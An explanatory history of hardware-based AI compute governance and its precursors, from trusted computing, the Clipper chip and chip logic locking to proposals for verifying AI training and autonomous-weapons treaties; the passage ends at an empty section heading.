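# Precursors of on-chip AI governance before 2023

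## On-chip governance and the security tools behind it

On-chip governance is the use of features inside AI chips to check or limit what people do with those chips. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the calculations behind AI models. The graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres are the main example, and Google's TPUs are another. Since 2023 researchers have published designs for chips that would report their location, measure how much work they do, or stop working unless a regulator gave permission. Many of these designs have not been built, but they rely on parts that companies had already been shipping for years for different reasons.

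Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as hardware functionality that serves an AI policy goal. The definition covers network cards and switches as well as accelerators, and it does not require new silicon. Sometimes changing the firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a device, would be enough. Everyday versions already exist. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, which will not install unauthorised applications, and video games that use a standard security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), to stop cheats.

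### Three jobs for a chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism can report how people use a chip, restrict that use, or protect secrets while someone proves a claim.

Location checks are a simple case of reporting. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. CNAS favours this check for export controls because officials could confirm that a chip is not in China without learning its precise position or what it is being used for.

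An operating licence is one way to restrict a chip's use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design that disables a chip unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. This licence is data that the chip itself checks, separate from the export licence a seller needs to ship the chip abroad. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of these checks on a single chip, so that an attacker could not bypass the restriction by defeating just one.

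A secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, can keep secrets safe during a proof. Suppose an auditor wants to test a model for dangerous abilities, but the developer will not hand over the model and the auditor will not hand over the questions, since a developer who had seen them could prepare the model to pass. Both could load their half into an enclave, which would run the test and release only the result. Cloud companies already sell this kind of isolation as confidential computing, so that customers can run software that the machine's operator cannot read.

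Other writers divide the field in similar ways. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists verifiable reporting, licensing and isolation in GPU enclaves among existing proposals, which is nearly the division used here. Proposals often combine these functions. For example, a chip could check its location and shut down if it cannot establish where it is. But there is a trade-off between the functions. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a chip that enforces a rule on the spot has less need to send data to a regulator, so a stronger restriction can mean less surveillance.

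### Checking a chip's software from a distance

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During a training run, hundreds or thousands of chips pass data through the model for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Checkpoints protect the developer against a crash and can later serve as evidence of what the run did.

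A data centre's operator may want to convince an outsider that one of its chips ran only approved software. To offer stronger evidence than a written assurance, the operator needs cryptography.

The two sides need to refer to a program exactly, so they use a hash, a short fingerprint of data. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different program with the same hash. The outsider keeps a list of the hashes of approved programs. Hashes also work for weights. A developer can hand over the hash of a checkpoint today and the checkpoint itself months later, and if the checkpoint's hash matches the earlier one, the developer has not swapped the file in between.

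When the chip starts, it computes the hash of the software it loads. The hash reaches the outsider through a data centre whose operator may have reasons to alter it, so the chip adds a digital signature using a private key, a secret number stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since. The outsider also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its answer, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. This procedure is called remote attestation, and a TPM does much the same for an ordinary PC.

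The outsider's checks are reliable only if the private key stays inside the chip. If the data centre can copy the key out, it can sign whatever it likes on another computer, and every check will still succeed. The component that holds the key is therefore the root of trust, the part that all the other security claims depend on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has one. Ansari, drawing on a report from the research organisation RAND, describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a secure boot process that verifies the firmware's signature, and attestation reports that an enclave on a separate processor checks.

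From the report, the outsider learns only what the chip loaded at one moment. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers an owner who delays a firmware update that adds monitoring until shortly before an inspection. The remedy is to have the chip attest to the update at an earlier date and to block any return to older versions. The report also doesn't cover any chip that the data centre never disclosed. Approved software can still be used to train a harmful model. Shavit notes that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so checking the training run takes more than checking the firmware.

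A more basic difficulty is that the data centre's operator has the chip on its own premises and can spend as much as it likes on time and equipment to attack it. Engineers can respond with tamper resistance, which makes interference hard. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for measures that raise the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. Or engineers can settle for tamper evidence, which doesn't prevent interference but leaves traces, such as a broken seal, that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply.

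Shavit relies heavily on tamper evidence. Hardware security specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection. Ansari also prefers tamper evidence, by analogy with nuclear inspections. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for a compliance processor attached to AI chips, sets a much stricter standard, under which there must be no viable way to bypass the check, even through sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable.

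The appropriate standard depends on the opponent. Tamper evidence deters an owner who wants to cheat while appearing compliant, which is the opponent Shavit assumes. It does little against a government that is willing to break an agreement and doesn't mind being caught. It also requires inspectors with access to the chips. The stronger standard avoids these problems but isn't available off the shelf. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the existing research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed that heat through whatever encloses it. They add that chip security has historically aimed to protect the user, but here the user may be the attacker.

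### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute, meaning processing power, is a better place to intervene than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other inputs to an AI model. Code and data are easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and sellers can withhold them, and the tens of thousands of chips behind an advanced model need a large building and a great deal of electricity. The paper rates each input on how easy it is to detect, to deny to someone and to measure, and on how few suppliers it has. Compute scores "high" on all four, and no other input scores "high" on any.

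Those ratings are the authors' own judgement, but the facts about supply are firmer. When they wrote, one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only ASML built, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs. A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips could also leave phones, cars and home computers unaffected. O’Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

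Proponents acknowledge most of the weak points in the case. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous models may never need much. Shavit adds that once a model has been trained, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on consumer hardware. Control over chips therefore mainly affects the creation of the largest models and has much less effect on their spread. Chip supply may also become less concentrated, now that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip projects. Sastry and colleagues also count the power to monitor or switch off large numbers of chips among the risks of the approach.

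Even where the case holds, counting chips does not reveal what they compute, or where they are a year after the sale. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but CNAS found two years later that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who had a chip once it left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Since officials cannot tell one use from another, they apply the controls to all buyers of chips above a performance threshold, including harmless ones. On-chip mechanisms are an attempt to keep some control over the chips, or at least some knowledge of them, after the sale.

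### 2023, and the question of influence

Before 2023, suggestions for overseeing AI through hardware were mostly scattered. Nobody had worked out in one place what a chip should record, how an inspector would check the record, and how to find chips that an owner had hidden. Shavit's March 2023 paper addressed all three and estimated how many chips inspectors would need to sample. Shavit presented it as a high-level plan with open problems, not a design ready to build.

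Official interest followed within months. In October 2023, as it tightened the export controls, the US Department of Commerce asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls. In January 2024, CNAS (2024) announced *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that it said "introduces the concept of 'on-chip governance'". The report argued that export controls are inadequate on their own because they must be broad to be effective, and broad controls harm US chip firms. The phrase may have been new, but the idea was at least ten months old, and Shavit had taken much of the method from work published in 2021.

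Old and new ideas in this field often look alike, so a citation is the best evidence that one led to the other. Shavit writes that the analysis of training records is "heavily inspired" by the literature on proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme in which a developer shows that it trained a model by handing over its checkpoints, data and settings for spot checks. Few citations are so explicit. Shavit also cites Tim Hwang's earlier writing on computing power, but only for highlighting the subject, not as the source of a mechanism.

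Shared authors are weaker evidence. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin worked on a 2020 report about verifiable claims in AI, which has a section on hardware, and both co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry and colleagues. Onni Aarne worked on the CNAS report and later on *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie 2025), which concerns a processor that makes verifiable claims about an AI chip's behaviour. Overlaps like these make it very likely that the later authors knew the earlier work, but they do not establish which ideas, if any, the authors carried over. For instance, the 2024 paper cites the 2020 report, but partly for a definition of AI.

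The remaining cases rest on similarity alone. Intel sells On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of a chip once the customer has bought a licence. It resembles the operating licences in AI proposals, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an example already in commercial use. The comparison is good evidence that a company can build and sell such a product, but it provides no evidence that anyone got the idea from Intel. Similarity is an especially poor guide to influence in computer security, because people solving the same problem tend to need the same components. Engineers who need a distant machine to identify itself will probably use a secret key and a signature whether or not they have read each other's work.

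## Trusted computing and its critics, 1993–2014

Thirty years before Shavit's paper, the US government tried to build a policy into a chip. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen. The National Security Agency designed it and kept the cipher secret. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, an arrangement called key escrow. Investigators with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

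At the start of a call, the Clipper chip sent a block of data from which anyone with the escrowed key could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt unless the block passed a check, which was meant to prevent anyone from using the cipher without escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was too weak. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass, and a modified phone could keep trying blocks until one did.

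Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze. Nobody had to buy it, free encryption software gave no key to anyone else, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the plan. By 1996 the administration had given it up, though officials kept proposing escrow in other forms. One was Al Gore's "Trusted Third Party", a service that would keep a copy of a user's key in case the FBI needed it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, thought the name accurate. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he explained that the US Department of Defense calls a component trusted if it can break the security policy. Patients trust a doctor with their records in this sense, because the doctor could leak them.

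### The TPM and Palladium

The next attempt came from industry and was called trusted computing. Anderson traces it to an Intel programme of the mid-1990s to build security functions into the PC's main processor. The serial number in the Pentium III was an early step, and the public disliked it so much that Intel seems to have paused and looked for partners. Intel, Microsoft, IBM and others formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which published its first specification in 2000 and was later renamed the Trusted Computing Group. The alliance specified a security chip, the TPM, and by May 2002 IBM was selling ThinkPad laptops with one inside.

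Microsoft's own plan, Palladium, was more ambitious. It combined a similar chip with changes to the processor and a small protected core in Windows. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described four features that Microsoft wanted from the new hardware: isolating each program's memory from other programs, protecting the path from keyboard to program to screen, tying stored data to particular software, and supporting remote attestation. Seth Schoen found security benefits in all four. He also corrected the common misconception that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved programs, which the specifications did not require.

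### Measured boot, step by step

A PC starts in stages. A small piece of start-up code runs the firmware, the firmware runs a bootloader, and the bootloader runs the core of the operating system, called the kernel. In a measured boot, each stage computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM before handing over control. This hash is the measurement. The TPM combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

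*new value = hash(old value followed by the measurement)*

Software can only add measurements to the register and cannot set it to a value of its choice. The register returns to its starting value when the machine restarts.

As a simplified example, suppose that instead of using a real hash, the TPM multiplies the register's old value by 10, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. The firmware's measurement is 12, the approved bootloader's is 45, and the kernel's is 30. Someone then alters the bootloader, which changes its measurement to 46.

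| Component | Register after approved start-up | Register after altered start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 68 | 69 |
| Kernel | 31 | 41 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the final values differ because the kernel's measurement is added to a register that already includes the altered bootloader's measurement. The bootloader can't hide the change because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran.

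An attacker could easily defeat the toy rule by loading a different kernel that measured 20, which would bring the register back to 31. A real hash prevents this because nobody can feasibly find a later measurement that cancels an earlier change. The remaining weak point is the small piece of code that runs first, which everyone has to trust because nothing measures it.

Measuring software does not stop it from running, so a PC with an altered bootloader still starts. David Safford of IBM Research, who had tested his claims on a machine with the chip installed, stressed in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the chip answers requests and cannot control what the processor executes. Measurements restrict access to data through a function called sealing, in which the TPM encrypts data and later releases it only if the register holds the same value as before. In Schoen's example,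 a virus could email an encrypted private diary to strangers, but they could not read it on their machines. If the virus had altered the encryption software, the diary would stay locked on the owner's machine too.

### The signed report

Sealing protects data on one machine. Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check the register too. The TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's random number, and the PC returns the signed values with a list of everything it measured. The verifier applies the same update rule to the list. If the result matches the signed values, the list is complete and in the right order, and the verifier can compare each entry with the software it expected.

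The random number prevents an operator who runs approved software on Monday and installs altered software on Tuesday from reusing Monday's report. In the toy example, Monday's report shows 31 and has a valid signature from the chip, but it cannot contain a number that the verifier picked on Tuesday.

A trustworthy signature must also come from a real TPM rather than a program imitating one, so each chip has a permanent endorsement key whose public half the manufacturer can record. Using that key for every report would let websites track the machine, so the specification allowed an outside authority to certify separate signing keys without identifying the machine. Safford reported that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to. In 2002, IBM's chips could therefore protect a user's files, but outsiders could not yet verify that the chips were genuine, so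 the feature that most alarmed critics was still largely a plan.

### The dispute over control

Schoen objected that routine attestation would remove a protection most people had never thought of as one. Nobody at the other end of a network connection could be sure what software a PC was running. When some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Users of rival browsers did the same when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned them away. Attestation would end this practice, since the report would list the browser actually in use. A company with enough market power could then dictate its visitors' software and shut out products such as Samba, a free substitute for a Windows file server. Schoen argued that attestation did not distinguish between software that protects the owner from attackers and software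 that protects a third party from the owner.

Anderson's main argument was economic. In 2003 a law firm that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office had to install a rival product, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once the firm held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need signed permission from each of them. Economists had concluded that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. Any technology that raised this cost would make Microsoft more valuable and its customers easier to overcharge.

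Anderson also worried about what courts and governments would do. If a record company could order music players to delete a pirated song, a court could order word processors to delete a libel, and a dictator's police could erase everything a dissident had ever written. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined a US president in 2010 with two red buttons, one that fired missiles at China and one that turned off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more, though he conceded that this was a slight exaggeration. Two decades later, Sastry and colleagues raised a closely similar risk about the power to switch off large numbers of AI chips, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that Anderson influenced them.

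Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, saw trusted computing as a threat to freedom. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, an essay first written in 2002, he called it "treacherous computing". He argued that a computer should obey its owner, but a trusted computer would contain keys that its owner could not read. Programs would download new rules and enforce them, and a computer that stopped downloading the rules would lose some of its functions. Declining to buy one would not help much if everyone else's documents required it, so Stallman called for organised, collective refusal.

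Both writers also pointed to a bill, sponsored by Senator Fritz Hollings, that would have made such technology compulsory in consumer electronics. Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after him. The bill failed, so the pressure to adopt the chip would have to come from the market.

Defenders replied that owners could always decline to use the chip. Safford wrote that they could switch it off in the PC's settings, leave out its driver, or, on IBM's version, unplug it. But Anderson pointed out that the chip would then withhold the keys to the owner's files and bank account, and that by 2008 owners might find this intolerable. Schoen made a similar point about Intel's planned security hardware in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), warning that even opt-in technology could reduce owners' control.

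Safford had the stronger case on the facts. He was answering the first version of Anderson's FAQ, *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), in which the chip controlled start-up and checked the PC against lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers. No such lists existed in the specification or in any product. In his revised version, Anderson describes the chip as passive and assigns the checking to the core of Microsoft's operating system. Safford also argued that blaming the TPM for copy protection, which he disliked too, was like banning encryption because terrorists might use it. He pointed out that the chip's designers had not tried to protect it from physical attack by its owner, which serious copy protection would require.

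Much of this disagreement arose because Safford described the chip that IBM was selling, while the critics described what others might build around it. On PCs, events favoured Safford for a long time. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a means of enforcing copy restrictions through attestation and judged the existing chips harmless. In 2022 he added that the newer TPM 2.0 did support attestation. By then Google was offering app makers a way to check that a phone ran an official version of Android, and some banking apps refused to work on modified versions. This closely resembled the example of the bank and the browser that Schoen had given nearly twenty years earlier, though on a different device.

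Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, made a more general defence, which Anderson reported as a "mildly charitable view". Needham argued that it is sometimes right to constrain the user, for example to stop a car's owner from winding back the odometer before selling it. An odometer records use for the benefit of someone other than the owner, and the owner has a motive to falsify it. Inspectors later wanted AI chips to keep a similar record that their owners could not falsify.

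### Owner override

Schoen wanted to keep attestation but change how it worked. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) sketched his idea, which he called Owner Override, and the EFF paper developed it a year later. It would let an owner who was physically present and had the right credentials tell the TPM to sign a report describing any software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect tampering that a customer didn't know about, but a customer who had changed the software deliberately could control what the bank saw.

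Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* supported the proposal as a way to remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that manufacturers had so far resisted it. The Trusted Computing Group published design principles that mentioned the risks to competition and to the balance of power over the PC. EFF (2004) replied that the principles should shape the technology from the start and that existing TPM features were open to abuse.

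The override would make attestation useless for inspecting the owner. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a data centre has replaced its approved firmware. With ordinary attestation, a valid report brings that chance close to zero. With the override, a cheating owner can send the same report as an honest one, so the chance stays at one in ten. The override requires physical presence, but a data centre's operator is there every day. Attestation would still protect the owner against outsiders and disloyal staff, who lack the owner's credentials.

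Schoen acknowledged this drawback, writing that his proposal would disappoint developers who want to trust remote computers while distrusting their owners. His two examples were preventing cheating in online games and running volunteer projects that spread a scientific calculation over strangers' PCs. He thought the loss was acceptable because PCs had never offered such assurance. An inspector of AI training, however, would use the technology precisely to get that assurance.

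The idea still fails if someone else counts as the owner. Schoen noted that a company could keep the credentials for its employees' PCs, so that only the company could override a report. A chip maker could likewise lease chips to a data centre and keep the credentials. The override would still exist, but the people running the machines, whom Schoen wanted to protect, could not use it.

The original TPM design gives owners a weaker right that fits inspections better, which is to withhold a report but not to falsify one. Schoen objected that home users would come under heavy pressure to comply. In an inspection regime that pressure is intended, and a missing report gives the inspector a reason to visit.

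Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) compared the override with a regulation against misusing the measurements in a report. It did not say which was better, but guessed that lawyers would prefer the regulation and technologists the override. The regulation works even when the owner is the suspect, because it limits what the recipient may do with a report and leaves the report itself accurate. For example, the law could let a regulator check a data centre's firmware but forbid using the result to favour one software supplier.

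Safford gave the defenders' main reassurance when he told PC owners that they had little to fear from a chip that was never built to resist them. That reassurance fails when an inspector relies on the chip's reports, because the inspector needs a chip that can resist its owner.

Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasts two kinds of TPM. A "lockdown" TPM lets a computer start only software signed by parties the chip already trusts, while a "certainty" TPM lets the owner choose the trusted signers. By then, some critics had stopped objecting to the chip itself and objected instead to who chose the keys.

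### Chips that stay locked until the designer sends a key

A separate line of research assumed from the beginning that whoever held the chip might cheat. Most chip designers pay outside factories to make their chips, and the factory needs the complete design. It can then use the same production masks to make extra copies at little additional cost and sell them itself. In *Hardware Metering*, Koushanfar uses the title term for methods of tracking chips after manufacture, and names such overproduction as one of the threats.

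In *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed chips that would leave the factory locked. Tiny manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different, and a small added circuit turns these differences into an identifying number. The chip's control logic moves between a fixed set of states, to which the designer adds a very large number of non-working ones. When the chip first powers up, its identifying number determines its starting state. With 100 working states and 30 bits to number all the states, the chance of starting in a working one is below one in ten million.

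The factory reads out the chip's starting state and sends it to the designer. Only the designer has the map needed to work out the key, which is the sequence of inputs that leads back to normal operation. Each chip starts in a different state, so a key for one does not unlock the others, and the designer knows how many keys it has issued.

Some of the added states are "black holes", with no way out. They trap an attacker who guesses at random. The designer could also monitor an internet-connected chip after sale and disable it remotely by sending it into a black hole. Alkabani and Koushanfar also suggested using the technique to certify that a particular chip had performed a computation. The 2007 scheme resembles the operating licences later proposed for AI chips in function, since both make a chip's operation depend on someone else's permission, but it was aimed at dishonest factories.

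Alkabani and Koushanfar tested their lock in software, by adding it to standard test circuits. They did not make a physical chip, having been quoted $500,000 for one. On the largest circuit, the lock increased the area by less than 1 per cent. Random guessing took roughly 560,000 to 610,000 attempts on average to open a lock with 15 extra bits. With a black hole added, guessing never succeeded within the limit of a million attempts.

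Other versions gave the designer finer control. *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, by Alkabani and Koushanfar, described a way for the owner of each block within a chip to enable or disable that block separately. *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008) described another method, presented in October 2007, that could keep checking a chip while it ran and switch it off.

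The same article announced EPIC, short for Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits, by Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov. EPIC inserts extra logic gates into the chip's wiring, each connected to one bit of a secret key. Each gate passes its signal unchanged if the bit is right and flips it if the bit is wrong, which makes the chip miscalculate. The designer sends the key in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts it internally, so the factory never handles the unencrypted key.

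Six years later, one of EPIC's inventors helped find a way around the lock. A locked chip fails the factory's quality tests, so the factory has to unlock chips before testing them. Plaza and Markov showed in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* that an attacker could work out the key from the test results. Their program starts with a random key and counts the wrong bits in the circuit's output. It flips one key bit at a time, keeps any change that reduces the errors, and starts again if it gets stuck. This usually finds the key, because a partly correct key tends to produce partly correct output. They proposed a lock that gives correct outputs for the factory's test inputs under any key, but wrong outputs for other inputs unless the key is correct. The designer could then wait to unlock the chip until it had left the factory.

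EPIC still offered some protection after the attack, because a factory that had found the key would have to alter the production masks to enter it directly, which takes skill and money. EPIC's inventors had aimed to make physical tampering unprofitable, and Plaza and Markov doubted that any effective defence exists against someone who can reverse-engineer, copy and alter a chip design. A factory on thin margins may well give up, but a government that wants the chips for military reasons might not care about the cost.

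## First proposals to oversee AI through hardware, 2009–2018

While engineers were locking chips against dishonest factories, a few writers on the long-term risks of AI were asking whether an international agreement could restrain its development. They looked to nuclear arms control, which was a discouraging precedent. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) considers the possibility that software as capable as skilled people would design its own successors too quickly for humans to supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI development. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat such rules, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how controlling AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. The abstract does not mention hardware. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation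 vs. AI Arms Race* cited the paper for the point that private AI developers will find it harder to work in secret as governments get better at surveillance.

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) did discuss computers, but as an obstacle to controlling AI. They thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and an accident could harm everyone. But compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can look for the rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment that a nuclear programme needs, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Verification would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member country. Punishing a state for cheating might not work, since a state whose secret project had succeeded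 could be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

Shulman and Armstrong described inspectors monitoring computers without any help from the hardware. They did not propose adding a feature to chips or limiting who could buy them. The difficulty they described is real if AI runs on the same computers as other software, but it is much smaller if advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, as Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024.

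### Controlling the factories

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, revised several times since) argues that governments could delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, by regulating the factories that make chips. Emulation would take enormous computing power. That power depends on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip at a lower cost per transistor, and the trend depends on a small number of extremely expensive factories.

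The aim was to delay emulation relative to AI written from scratch, rather than to slow AI in general. Branwen reasoned that emulation depends mostly on hardware, while an AI written from scratch depends more on mathematical insight, so slower progress in chips would make the latter more likely to arrive first. Branwen declined to argue that this would be good, and the essay mostly considers whether anyone could slow chip progress. It credits an earlier, informal version of the proposal to Anthony Berglas.

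Much of the evidence concerns how concentrated and fragile the industry is. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the price of a new factory had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to about $5 billion in 2010. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip factory dropped for roughly 0.07 seconds. The factory took two days to return to full operation, and the world's output of that type of memory fell by an estimated 7.5 per cent for the quarter. Hard drive prices stayed high for years after floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a region that made a quarter of the world's drives. Branwen had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive in March 2011 and expected to get twice the capacity for about the same money a year later, but the cheapest drive on sale by then was a 2-terabyte model at $120.

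Hard drives are not processors, and the drive makers were merging into three companies at the time, which may explain part of the slow recovery. The examples support the claim that trouble at a few sites can affect a whole industry. They are weaker evidence on whether governments would agree to cause such trouble on purpose. Branwen thought that only states could cause it, since terrorists lack the means to destroy a chip factory. He also thought that a secret factory would be hard to run because of the power, water and space it needs.

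A factory rule would control only the supply of chips. It would apply before a chip was made, treat a buyer who wanted to emulate a brain the same as one who wanted to play games, and have no effect on chips already sold. Branwen admitted that it would raise the price of processing power for everyone, including people in poor countries. Sastry and colleagues make the same argument from concentration about TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, although this evidence shows only that the two share an argument.

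### A sealed record of who gave the order

A device that records how a machine is used first appears in this literature in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. They proposed a treaty that would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but still allow remote-controlled ones.

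Such a treaty is hard to verify because the two kinds of weapon can be physically identical. An armed drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software, or a changed setting, to start choosing its own targets. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that the software contained no such option, and they expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. They proposed requiring proof, after an attack, that a person had ordered it, instead of inspecting what the weapon could do.

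The proof would work as follows.

1. An operator at a console selects a target and gives the order to fire. The console stores what the operator saw on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands it received, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might sit in physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The stretch of data up to and including the order becomes the official record of the attack. The state keeps it and shows it to nobody.
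3. A small device attached to the console stores a hash of the record together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box", as opposed to a black one, because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to examine.
4. The console's glass box sends the hash and the time over the normal communications link to a second glass box on the weapon. When the weapon fires, the second box notes the time and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
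5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically. They check that the boxes are working and properly installed, and they copy the stored hashes and times into a central archive.
6. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the archive.

If the console's box records an order at 14:03:07 and the weapon's box records a shot at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the shot. The weapon's box also holds the hash from the console, which shows that the two were in contact at the time. If the shot came at 14:03:05, the order cannot have caused it, because the shot came first. A state could not cover up the discrepancy by writing a new record, because the new record's hash would differ from the one the inspectors had already collected.

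The scheme lets a state keep its tactics secret but still holds it to its account of events. It also gives an honest state a way to refute a false accusation. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who broke into the archive would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times stored beside them would show when and how often a state had used force.

A matching hash cannot show that a record was true to begin with. For example, a state could film an actor at a console while software gave the orders. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claimed only that the evidence would be hard to forge. The scheme also relies on the glass boxes working as designed between inspections, when they are held by the state they are supposed to check. In computer security terms, the glass box is the root of trust. In their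 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann call for it to be tamper-proof but do not explain how to make it so.

The records also would not settle how much the person contributed. An operator who approved every target one second after the machine suggested it would still leave a complete and valid record. Gubrud and Altmann addressed this through rules rather than hardware. Their treaty would require commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. It might also require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. The stored screen images would help an inquiry decide whether people had followed these rules, but the hash would not.

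Finally, a state could leave a weapon unregistered, so that it had no glass box and left no record, or it could keep an autonomous mode in a registered weapon unused until a major war. Gubrud and Altmann expected tests of any militarily important system to be too large to hide. In a shorter piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argued that the records would deter cheating if states combined them with routine inspections and ordinary intelligence work. But they accepted in the 2013 paper that stronger measures might be necessary for weapons that could upset the strategic balance.

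ICRAC's own announcement, Sauer's *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* (2013), fairly described the technical part as a "first conceptual sketch". The mechanism needs a trustworthy hardware device fixed to the equipment, but the device sits beside the weapon's computer, not inside an AI chip. It records the human order and not the processor's calculations. As in later plans for AI chips, the owner keeps the full record, an inspector holds only its hash, and the two are compared if there is a dispute. Shavit's 2023 plan for checking training runs divides the work in much the same way, but that is only a resemblance.

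CSET's *AI Verification*, a later report from a research centre at Georgetown University, returned to the software inspection that the 2013 paper had rejected. It proposed that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the part that fires the weapon. This makes the inspection less intrusive and, unlike the glass box, addresses what the machine is able to do. Here too, the connection to Gubrud and Altmann is the shared subject.

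### The secure hardware appendix of 2018

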